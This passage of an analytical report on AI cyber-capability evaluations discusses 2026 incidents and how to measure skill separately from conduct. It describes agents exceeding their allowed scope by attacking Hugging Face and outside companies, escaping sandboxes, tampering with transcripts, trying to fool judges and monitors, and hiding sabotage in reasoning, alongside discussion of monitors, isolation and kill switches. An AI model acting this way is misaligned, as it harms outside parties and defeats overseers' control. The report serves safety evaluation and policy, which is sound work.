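Whether an exploit of a different flaw should count depends on what the designers want to know. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the compiled versions of a program from before and after a security fix. The agents had to work out what the fix had changed and break into the old version. As in ExploitGym, a matching flag was not enough, and the researchers checked by hand how the agent had obtained it.

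But *CyberBinGym* gives credit for exploiting any flaw in the program. In at least 4 of the 26 successful runs, the agent judged the fixed flaw too weak and exploited another one. Those runs would have failed under ExploitGym's rule, even though the agents showed they could find a flaw and write an exploit for it.

*CyberBinGym* also scores triggering a flaw separately from exploiting one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 triggered the fixed flaw in 88 of 100 tasks but obtained the flag by a real exploit in only 20. A score based on flags alone would not have shown that the model could trigger the flaw in most tasks.

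Other unintended routes show much less hacking ability, or a different kind:

| Route | Where agents used it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a different flaw in the target program | ExploitGym | real exploit-writing skill, but not with the named flaw |
| Finding a walkthrough online | Cybench | an ability to search |
| Flooding a server until it stops responding | CVE-Bench | very little |
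| Working out how the benchmark generates its flags | OpenAI's July tests | good deduction, but no exploit of the target |
| Entering a real company's systems through weak passwords | Irregular's environments | basic hacking skill |
| Entering Hugging Face through newly discovered flaws | OpenAI's July tests | advanced hacking by many agents together |

The Hugging Face attack is direct evidence about the kind of ability that OpenAI's "Critical" threshold covers. OpenAI concluded from the incident that agents working together can attack hardened production systems. An agent could therefore fail its ExploitGym task while taking part in an attack that revealed abilities more dangerous than those a pass would have shown.

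The attack still can't replace a controlled measurement. About 700 agents shared their discoveries, so it doesn't show what one agent could have done alone. It also gives no success rate to compare with another model's, because no other model had the same opportunity against the same target. An evaluator should report such an attack beside the score as evidence of ability, but not count it in the score.

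### Would stricter rules lower the score?

Evaluators may worry that an agent told to stay in bounds will also avoid legitimate attacks. To find out, they would have to give the same model the same tasks and budget with and without that instruction, then compare how many tasks it solved by permitted routes. There is no public test of this kind.

The closest results don't show whether measures against cheating also prevent legitimate solutions. According to *CVE-Bench v2.0*, agents' success rates fell after the benchmark's developers made two major fixes to stop cheating. Scale AI found that models with search tools did about 15% worse when it blocked their access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks they were answering. Both drops are what one would expect if the models could no longer cheat.

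Some rules probably lower scores, because they forbid things a human researcher would normally do. CAISI used to tell agents in CVE-Bench not to look up more details of the flaw. It later decided this was too broad, and now lets agents download the target's source code but not read analyses of the flaw or ready-made exploits. It also added a rule that crashing the server by another method counts as a failure. CAISI doesn't report scores from before and after these changes.

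Internet limits raise the same problem. In CAISI's tests, agents mostly used the internet to install software, but in hacking tests they also consulted documentation and a public database of factored numbers, which helps break some ciphers. CAISI now runs coding tests offline but allows software installation and a list of approved sites in hacking tests. This still permits most of the legitimate uses it observed.

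*CyberBinGym* had similar limits. Its agents could install software from approved sources but had no web search. GPT-5.6 still triggered 88 of the 100 flaws, so a restricted test can record high skill. Wijayadi and colleagues did not run the same tasks with open internet access. That access might have raised the score through legitimate research, cheating or both.

A rule against attacking outside systems is narrower than a ban on research, and it could raise a score if agents spent the time on their assigned target instead. In preliminary tests on ExploitGym, OpenAI replaced its usual research prompt with the scaffold and system prompt from Codex, its coding product. The rate at which agents compromised out-of-scope systems fell by more than 99%. OpenAI did not report the matching ExploitGym scores alongside this result, so it is unclear whether the agents also solved fewer tasks.

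## How can a model's capability be separated from its conduct?

A capability estimate is a maximum. If an agent solves 30% of its tasks with a small token budget and 45% with a large one, the evaluator reports 45%, because the small budget limited the agent. But if the same agent attacks outside systems in 1% of runs with the small budget and 8% with the large one, both misconduct rates are correct, and the higher one doesn't replace the lower.

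Let a configuration *c* be one combination of model version, scaffold, prompt, tools and budget. Let S(*c*) be the share of tasks the agent solves under *c*, and V(*c*) the share of runs in which it goes out of bounds. The evaluator estimates capability by the largest S(*c*) they can find. The propensity to go out of bounds has no such single value, so a figure for V(*c*) means little unless the evaluator also reports *c*.

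The choice of tasks also affects measured propensity. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, the model reached the most severe stage of an attack in 29% of all simulated runs, but in 52% of runs on the ten scenarios that had most often led it to misbehave in early testing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that propensity results can become outdated as the conditions of use change. A deployer who can't predict those conditions has to rely more on measurements of what the agent can do.

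A single score that combines capability and conduct is hard to interpret. If an evaluator scores cheated tasks as failures, a low score could come from a weak agent or from a strong one that cheats. A low rate of misconduct is also ambiguous, because a weak agent may never get far enough to do any damage.

### OpenAI's test with production settings

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave its ExploitGym agents the Codex scaffold and the Codex system prompt, which encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. The rate at which the agents compromised out-of-scope systems fell to less than 1% of the baseline, which used a short, generic system prompt.

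This is the best public evidence that the set-up strongly affects how a model behaves on hacking tasks, but it is preliminary. OpenAI says the rate "can drop" this far, which may describe the best case. The technical report gives no baseline rate or number of runs for this result. It also describes the reduction twice, once with the Codex scaffold and once with ChatGPT's, so it is unclear whether OpenAI ran one comparison or two.

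OpenAI changed the scaffold and the prompt together, so the result can't show what either does alone. Separating them would take four conditions, and OpenAI has reported two:

| | Research prompt | Production prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Research scaffold | baseline | not reported |
| Codex scaffold | not reported | under 1% of baseline |

The missing conditions matter to evaluators because, if the prompt caused most of the reduction, they could add a few lines to their own prompts and keep the scaffold that elicits the best performance. AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra suggests that wording can have a large effect, since one sentence about scope cut the rate of the most severe attacks to about a sixth. That is still a much smaller reduction than OpenAI's, and it involved different tasks.

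A relative reduction is also a poor guide to how many incidents would remain. If 2% of agents compromise an outside system under research settings, a test with 20,000 agents would include 400 that do. Cutting the rate by 99% would still leave four, and in July a few agents were enough to find a way out and tell the others.

OpenAI also applied the automatic reviewer from its products to records of the July runs. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested, but the agents had not faced it, so they had no chance to adapt. They spent days trying to fool a judge that was not running, so they might have tried to fool the reviewer too. OpenAI does not say how many harmless actions the reviewer would have flagged.

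### What the incident counts allow

The disclosures from AISI and Anthropic include enough numbers to calculate rates. The intervals here are exact 95% confidence intervals, which assume that every run was independent and had the same chance of going wrong:

| Runs | Runs with an incident | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 in AISI's test | 9 of 43 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's test | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
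| Claude models in Anthropic's July review | 6 of 141,006 | 0.004% | 0.002% to 0.009% |

The two AISI rates come from the same test, so they are the easiest to compare. If the two models were equally likely to go out of bounds, a gap at least this large would appear by chance only about 2% of the time. That figure assumes the runs were independent, but they weren't, because some agents reused accounts and instructions that others had left online. AISI's public summary also doesn't give the number of runs each model had on each range or with the faulty prompt. The counts therefore suggest that Mythos 5 was more likely to go out of bounds in this test, but they don't establish by how much. AISI cautions that it saw few events under very specific conditions and can't yet say how likely they are elsewhere.

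Comparing AISI's figures with Anthropic's makes no sense. The rate for Mythos 5 at AISI is nearly 5,000 times the rate in Anthropic's review, yet Mythos 5 was also one of the models Anthropic reviewed. The difference mostly reflects what each organization counted:

- Every agent at AISI had internet access, but many of those in Anthropic's total may not have.
- AISI counted any action outside the scope of the test, including creating fake accounts. Anthropic counted break-ins at real organizations. By Anthropic's standard, AISI's ten runs would probably shrink to one or none.
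- AISI combined automated scanning of all 122 runs with expert review, whereas Anthropic's AI-led search missed a batch.

Even the interval for Anthropic's rate is too narrow, because four of the six runs involved the same task and the same confusingly named company. Anthropic has not published how many times it ran that task. Claude broke into the company in 20% of attempts if there were 20, and 0.2% if there were 2,000.

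The choice of denominator can change the result enormously. When Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, the total rose to seven runs with a break-in, or roughly one in 69 million. That is about 3,000 times lower than the July rate, although the company had found one more break-in and the models had not changed. The Hugging Face figures also depend on the denominator. The attackers made up 58% of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, but at most 3.5% of all the agents if OpenAI launched at least 20,000. A confidence interval for either figure would be misleading because the agents recruited one another.

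Incident reports also leave out most of the information needed to estimate propensity. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) points out that the published accounts omit how many out-of-scope attempts came before the successful one and how many the defenses blocked. Two equally reckless models could therefore have very different incident records if one ran in a more secure sandbox.

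### What a clean record can rule out

Some models have never gone out of bounds in a published test. Their true rate may still be above zero. By the same formula as for repeated attempts, a model that misbehaves with probability *p* in each run has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of *n* clean runs in a row. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is approximately 3/*n*.

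In AISI's 100 simulated hacking scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues saw no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs of Claude Opus 5.5 or 500 runs of GPT-5.5. The upper bounds on the rate of such attempts are 1% and 0.6%, respectively. These bounds may be too low, because the researchers ran each scenario three times with Opus 5.5 and five times with GPT-5.5. If repeating a scenario always gave the same outcome, each model would have only 100 independent results, and the upper bound for both would be 3%.

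AISI's July test is weak evidence that any one of the other five models behaves better than Mythos 5, because each model's sample was small. The five had no out-of-bounds runs in 44 combined, which gives an upper bound of about 7% on the group's rate. If the runs were evenly divided, each model had about nine, and a model with Mythos 5's 21% rate would have roughly a 12% chance of completing nine runs without an incident.

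An evaluator can also use the rule to decide how many runs a test needs. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. If the baseline rate was 10%, OpenAI would need about 3,000 clean runs to show that the rate under its production settings was below 1% of the baseline, or 0.1%.

Only runs in which the model had a real chance to misbehave should count toward *n*. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. But two of the models, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5, often refused to take part in the research, and those refusals don't show whether they would have done the work honestly.

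### Propensity tests

The most direct way to measure conduct is to design a test for it. In AISI's hacking tests, a second AI model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulates the environment by inventing a plausible result for each command, so the agent can try to attack an outsider without affecting anyone real. Other models then grade the record using instructions that researchers have checked against human review.

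AISI divides an attack into five stages, from investigating an outsider to trying to deliver malicious code. Claude Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of runs but attempted delivery in only 8%, so the result depends heavily on which stage is counted. In 153 of its 200 runs, the model filled its context window before the test was due to end, so it might have gone further with a larger one.

A model's ability affects its results even in a test of conduct. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped before attacking, they mainly cited practical barriers, such as being unable to open an account. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that these models might attack more often where attacking is easier. Newer models such as Opus 5 mostly wrote that the attack would be harmful or out of scope, which is a better reason to expect restraint in other settings.

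The simulated rates also poorly predict behavior in an ordinary hacking test. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code in 60% of the simulated runs, but in the July test it took out-of-bounds actions of any kind in only 21%. The simulated rate is higher despite the stricter criterion, probably because the researchers asked for scenarios likely to elicit this behavior and started each one after a long series of failures. The simulations are more useful for comparing models under similar pressure. GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower rate than Mythos 5 in both the simulations and the July test.

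### Models that suspect a test

An agent that notices its surroundings are artificial may behave differently. It may attack because it thinks the internet is simulated and expects no harm, which makes the measured attack rate too high. It may also hold back because it thinks evaluators are testing its conduct, which makes the rate too low.

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example of the first problem. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it described the results of its commands as fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. Its 32% attack rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. But Astra also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real. In one case, it miscounted a 64-character string as 63 characters and treated the apparently missing character as a sign of a simulation. Its suspicion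 may sometimes have been an excuse for an attack rather than the reason it attacked.

The second problem is that Anthropic's newer models suspect an alignment test more often than Mythos 5 did. The rate of attempted attacks fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, but Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of that drop reflects better alignment and how much reflects a better ability to recognize the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs. When the researchers asked it directly about the purpose of the exercise, it identified a test of alignment in 45% of its answers. Both rates were much higher for the newer models.

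They recommend treating harmful conduct as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. That seems right, because in July Mythos 5 also said it was in a simulation when it was on the real internet. A clean record is harder to trust if the model suspected its conduct was being tested, because it might behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test.

### Reading the full record

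Evaluators can avoid the problems of simulation by looking for misconduct in the records of ordinary capability tests. Reviewers need the agent's reasoning as well as its visible work, because the two may not match. In a separate study, AISI gave models a history of work in which sabotage had already begun. When that history included reasoning about the sabotage and Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage, the model's reasoning did not match its presentation of the work in 65% of cases. The figure for two earlier Claude models was 5–8%. AISI does not know why Mythos Preview differed so much.

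A monitor that can read a model's reasoning may still miss misconduct. Anthropic concluded that its monitor, which reviews records after the fact, would probably have missed Mythos 5's attack through PyPI, because the model's reasoning presented the attack as justified.

Agents can tamper with the record too, as some did at OpenAI. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in doing so. They seemed uninterested in changing their recorded reasoning, though, so the investigators could still see what many of them had intended. Another agent might change its recorded reasoning as well. A separate record of network traffic would help, and *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* recommends keeping one alongside the transcripts.

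Reviewers also have to choose which runs to read. Wijk and colleagues looked only at agents that had used the message board. That was sensible for understanding the attack, but their sample can't show how often agents in the whole experiment went out of bounds.

### Reporting capability and violations together

*ScopeBench* (2026) measures capability and conduct on the same tasks. Each of its eight models first attempts a scenario with no stated scope, which measures its capability. In a separate trial, the model gets the same scenario with a scope that rules out every route to the goal, so any success means it broke the rules.

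The success rate under the stated scope is therefore a lower bound on the violation rate. If a model solves 80% of the scenarios without a scope and 50% with one, it broke the rules in at least half of the scoped trials. The 30-point drop may overstate the model's restraint, because it could also have broken the rules in some of the other trials and failed to reach the goal. This problem is worse for a weak model, which may break the rules often but rarely succeed. *ScopeBench* therefore estimates violations separately instead of relying on the drop in success.

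The models' raw capability ranged from 12.2% to 81.1%, and their estimated violation rates from 13% to 66%. Models with very similar capability sometimes differed considerably in how well they stayed within scope, so an evaluator can't predict a model's conduct from its capability score.

This is a good format for reporting results, but the violation rates apply to tasks with no permitted solution. An agent with a legitimate route might break the rules much less often. The design also can't show whether stating the scope makes an agent worse at legitimate hacking, because the second trial has no legitimate success to measure.

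### The missing comparison

No published study takes one model and one set of solvable hacking tasks, changes a single elicitation setting at a time, and reports both the score and the rate of out-of-bounds actions. Several come close:

| Comparison | What changed | Score reported alongside | Conduct reported alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, ExploitGym | cyber classifiers on or off | yes | no |
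| AISI's studies of token budgets | budget | yes | no |
| OpenAI's July runs | reasoning effort | no | yes |
| OpenAI's production test | scaffold and prompt together | no | yes |
| AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra | one sentence about scope | no | yes |
| *ScopeBench* | a stated scope | yes | yes, but with no permitted solution |

Evaluators therefore know that larger budgets raise scores, and they have some evidence that longer runs lead to more rule-breaking. They don't know how much more rule-breaking comes with a given increase in score. They know even less about the effects of internet access and of prompts that urge persistence.

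Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to studying common kinds of misconduct. An evaluator needs about 200 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the violation rate from 20% to 10%. Changing five settings one at a time, plus a baseline, would take 1,200 runs. This would cost about $100,000, using the earlier figure of $85 for a run of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Wijk and colleagues used four times that amount in free model access for their investigation. Rare misconduct would cost far more to study, because distinguishing a rate of 2% from 1% takes about 2,300 runs per condition.

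Safety is a greater difficulty, because an evaluator can't leave agents free to attack strangers in order to count how often they do it. The comparison would need a simulated internet, and some models would suspect it was fake. Comparing a model with itself reduces this problem if the model is equally suspicious in every condition. But suspicion may grow in longer runs, because the agent has more time to find mistakes in the simulation.

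## Can evaluators keep full elicitation and prevent harm?

Evaluators can probably prevent most of the kind of harm that occurred in 2026 without lowering capability scores much. Disabling classifiers and allowing large token budgets have the best evidence of raising scores, and evaluators can keep both practices. The remedies more likely to distort a score are cutting off the internet, dropping tasks with no known solution, and letting a monitor end runs.

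AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI each paused some testing after the summer's incidents while they made changes. By December, each had announced new controls:

| Organization | What it committed to | What it had done |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | tighter internet controls, live monitoring, better test design | made changes in all three areas and resumed most evaluations around October 1 |
| Anthropic | several layers of defense, and common rules for outside testers | resumed internal and external cyber evaluations by August 31, and cut live web access for internal evaluations by October |
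| OpenAI | stronger isolation, monitoring of agents' reasoning, clearer authority to stop a run | moved frontier training offline and extended monitoring to all internal use of models with tools by November 18 |

These are the organizations' own accounts of their progress. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes as a first phase. Anthropic also searched the records of its recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, so Irregular was not the only organization making such mistakes. None of the mistakes Anthropic found led to a break-in elsewhere.

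### Instructions and isolation

Under Anthropic's new rules, every prompt must state the targets, the permitted actions and the limits on network use. Testers should also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if someone leaves a connection open by mistake, which would make the claim false.

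Listing the targets in scope does part of the agent's reconnaissance for it, which makes the test a little easier. Evaluators can limit this by naming networks instead of individual machines. A detailed list of prohibitions may also make the agent suspect that its conduct is being tested, so its good behavior would be weaker evidence of how it acts elsewhere. Neither drawback is a good reason to leave the scope out of a capability test.

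Instructions alone are not enough, however. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so despite a rule that clearly excluded it. AISI added a sentence about scope to GPT-6 Astra's simulated tasks, which prevented most of the severe attacks, but they still occurred in 8% of runs.

Isolation can fail too. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before July, but agents still escaped through previously unknown flaws in the package server. At Irregular, the isolation was missing for about six months before anyone noticed. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described using the company's strongest models to attack its redesigned defenses. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. The exercise was meant to find such weaknesses under supervision, but the results also show how quickly a barrier can become outdated.

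Anthropic asks outside testers to run a similar check before they begin. The model under test looks for weaknesses in the sandbox while humans supervise it closely, and it has no internet access. If it gets out, it stops and reports the escape.

Instructions and isolation work best together when they fail for unrelated reasons. Whether a connection is left open by mistake doesn't depend on the agent's willingness to break rules, so a clear instruction could have stopped some of the agents at Irregular. In a breach, the two failures are related, because an agent that ignores its instructions is also more likely to look for a way out. Suppose 8% of agents ignore the scope and 1% of all agents can escape. If these traits were independent, 0.08% of agents would have both. If every agent that can escape also ignores the scope, 1% would have both, which is more than 12 times as many.

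### Should any high-risk test have internet access?

Anthropic's rules for cyber evaluations allow no internet access by default. The only outside connection should be to the model, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. AISI is adding finer controls to its cyber ranges and now requires a justification for each grant of internet access. Either policy would have addressed the open connections at Irregular and AISI.

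Restricting the agent's own internet access is not enough if a service it uses can go online, as OpenAI's package server could. OpenAI says its new controls should prevent one compromised service from opening a route to the internet or to the company's other internal networks.

AISI argues for allowing internet access in some tests because real attackers have it. They download tools, read about their targets, set up accounts and approach employees. A sealed range leaves most of this out, so a model could look less dangerous than it is. AISI's July incident supports this argument, because a simulated network with nobody to deceive would not have revealed that the agent was willing to manipulate a software maintainer. A simulated internet could include people, but models may recognize it as fake.

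The case for complete isolation is that open access puts people at risk who never agreed to take part in the test, including the maintainer and the companies that agents broke into. An evaluator can't undo the theft of the companies' data. AISI acknowledges that in several cases agents failed only narrowly and that the outcome depended on human vigilance, so a more capable agent might have succeeded. Nobody has published evidence that open access raises scores through legitimate work.

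The two positions are closer than they sound. Anthropic still considers allowing internet access for external tests that need it, if the testers can reliably detect and stop out-of-scope actions. In July, it called for a broader discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, after Claude submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions in tests and internal use.

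Isolation is the better default for hacking tests with the classifiers off. AISI's most practical reason for allowing internet access is that agents need tools, but a stocked offline library can supply them. Its stronger reason is that attackers also deal with real people and services, so evaluators would need to test those skills in a simulation. The score would still be somewhat uncertain because the simulation might be unconvincing. Evaluators can report that uncertainty, though, while live access would put people outside the test at risk.

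### Monitors that can stop a run

None of the disclosed break-ins happened under a live monitor built to stop the test if necessary. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, although it watched some high-risk evaluations live. OpenAI monitored models' reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in the July evaluations.

Anthropic's new classifier checks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. It blocks any such action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's system pages researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, they must pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, a central system can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

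OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, early enough to prevent the attack. But OpenAI had used hindsight to improve its monitoring for the investigation, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well the monitors would catch an unfamiliar attack.

An alarm also helps only if somebody acts on it and the controls work:

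| Case | When the alarm came | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package server, June | the day after agents took control | staff advised that the run could continue, and agents kept control until July 4 |
| AISI's cyber range, July | up to three days after the activity began | AISI stopped every run within an hour |
| OpenAI's research systems, July 19 | 12:03 UTC | responders began stopping runs about five and a half hours later |
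| OpenAI's training environment, September 20 | within 15 minutes | the automatic stop failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours |

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) describes the last case, in which a research model contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. A person acknowledged the alert three minutes after it appeared, but the run continued until someone stopped it manually. This happened during training, but a cyber evaluation would depend on the same kind of controls. A faster monitor would have made little difference in June, when the problem was the decision to continue, or in September, when it was the broken shutdown.

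After the September escape, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now monitors most internal and external use, including all internal use that involves tools.

Monitoring can lower a capability score through false alarms. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one legitimate action in 10,000 and ends the run whenever it does. The chance that it wrongly ends a run of *n* actions is

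1 − 0.9999^*n*.

The chance of at least one false alarm is about 2% over 200 actions and 18% over 2,000. The monitor would therefore most often interrupt long attacks, the kind that large token budgets are meant to reveal. False alarms are more likely in hacking tests because the agent's legitimate work already looks like an attack.

Anthropic reduces this problem by asking testers to tell the monitor the scope of the exercise, so it can distinguish the target from everything else. Pausing a run for review also disrupts the evaluation less than ending it, because the agent can continue if the alarm was false. Evaluators who end runs should publish how many they ended, since readers otherwise can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or interrupted runs.

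Monitors may become less reliable as models improve. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. Watching the agent's network activity helps catch what its reasoning doesn't show, and Anthropic asks testers to monitor an agent's actions and network traffic as well as its thinking.

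### Checking that tasks have solutions

Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle before they run it. AISI is adding checks that its tasks have correct instructions and that agents can solve them by the intended route. Both measures should catch missing files, offline targets and contradictory prompts. They also improve the measurement, because a failure on a broken task doesn't measure a model's hacking ability.

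The requirement is harder to meet for exploit-writing benchmarks. If an evaluator dropped the 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, leaving 700, the score of a model that solved 350 tasks would rise from 39% to 50% with no gain in capability. The evaluator would also miss the first time a new model could solve one of the dropped tasks.

Evaluators can instead keep the unproven tasks in a separate group, with stricter isolation and a reliable way for agents to give up. The evaluation then still measures performance on the hardest tasks. Agents have just as much incentive to cheat on them, so the isolation has to be good.

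Checking this many tasks also takes a lot of work. In April, before the incidents became known, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks and openings for cheating. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

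Repairing training tasks may do more good than repairing evaluation tasks, because it could weaken the model's tendency to cheat. To test this idea, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that were open to cheating. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, the trained model showed a tendency to break out of its sandbox and attack outside infrastructure. It misbehaved more than the same model before this training and more than several of Anthropic's public models. The training used an unusually high concentration of flawed environments, chosen for the purpose, so the experiment shows that such training can cause the behavior but not how much it contributed to the real incidents.

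OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This should help agents that get stuck. It might also teach models to give up on hard tasks they could have solved, which would lower their scores. Evaluators can check for this by measuring how often models trained with these graders stop early on tasks with known solutions.

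### Terms for outside testers

After its misunderstanding with Irregular, Anthropic asked every organization that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the new rules, which it also follows internally. In August, OpenAI announced that it would review how it assesses requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, when testers must stop a run, and how quickly they must report an incident.

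Stricter terms reduce the time outside testers have to evaluate models. While Anthropic's external cyber evaluations were paused, outsiders could not run these tests on its unreleased models. Anthropic also recommends testing the sandbox at length before a large series of runs. If the developer doesn't extend the schedule, that work leaves less time for the evaluation, and a rushed test is likely to underestimate the model's capabilities. Small organizations may struggle to build a live monitor.

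Testers may also lose independence if a developer decides whether their monitoring is good enough, because the developer can then delay a test whose results might embarrass it. There is no evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI has done this, but the conflict of interest is a good reason to have a standard that developers don't control.

The published plans for such a standard are voluntary. One is the white paper that Irregular was preparing in August. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes that AISI and developers work together on good practice that could later inform formal standards. AISI says it is not seeking to impose requirements.

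OpenAI has asked for binding rules in some areas. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to require developers and the companies that host or deploy models to secure the systems they control. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from OpenAI, argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The second proposal covers training, so it would not by itself regulate a capability test at an outside company.

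### Legal responsibility

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The state alleges that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

The events of May and June support that allegation, because OpenAI's staff had seen agents misuse the package server before the company gave agents another one. In OpenAI's favor, the agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about, but the company may still have had reason to expect an escape attempt.

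Criminal liability is less clear. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that a person must knowingly hack something to break hacking law. OpenAI did not tell its agents to attack Hugging Face and did not know about the attack at the time. Whether OpenAI knew may matter less in California's case, since the reported allegation concerns its precautions.

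Anthropic faces political pressure over how much it has disclosed. In a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress called the company's unwillingness to provide information "deeply concerning". They asked it to commit to publishing a complete timeline and METR's findings in full. TechSpot also reports a Senate investigation into the Hugging Face attack.

Reuters reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The Commission had reportedly already asked both companies how they contain and test their models. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

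Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. This argument is strongest for OpenAI's internal research model, which the company never planned to release, and weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model.

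The exemption also does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that escapes from a simulation by accident doesn't fit that definition well, so this exclusion may not help the Commission much.

The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise from a model's development. That duty would mean little if everything a developer did before release were exempt. But the duty applies only to models the Act covers, so the Commission would have to show that an unreleased research model is covered or base its case on the released models involved.
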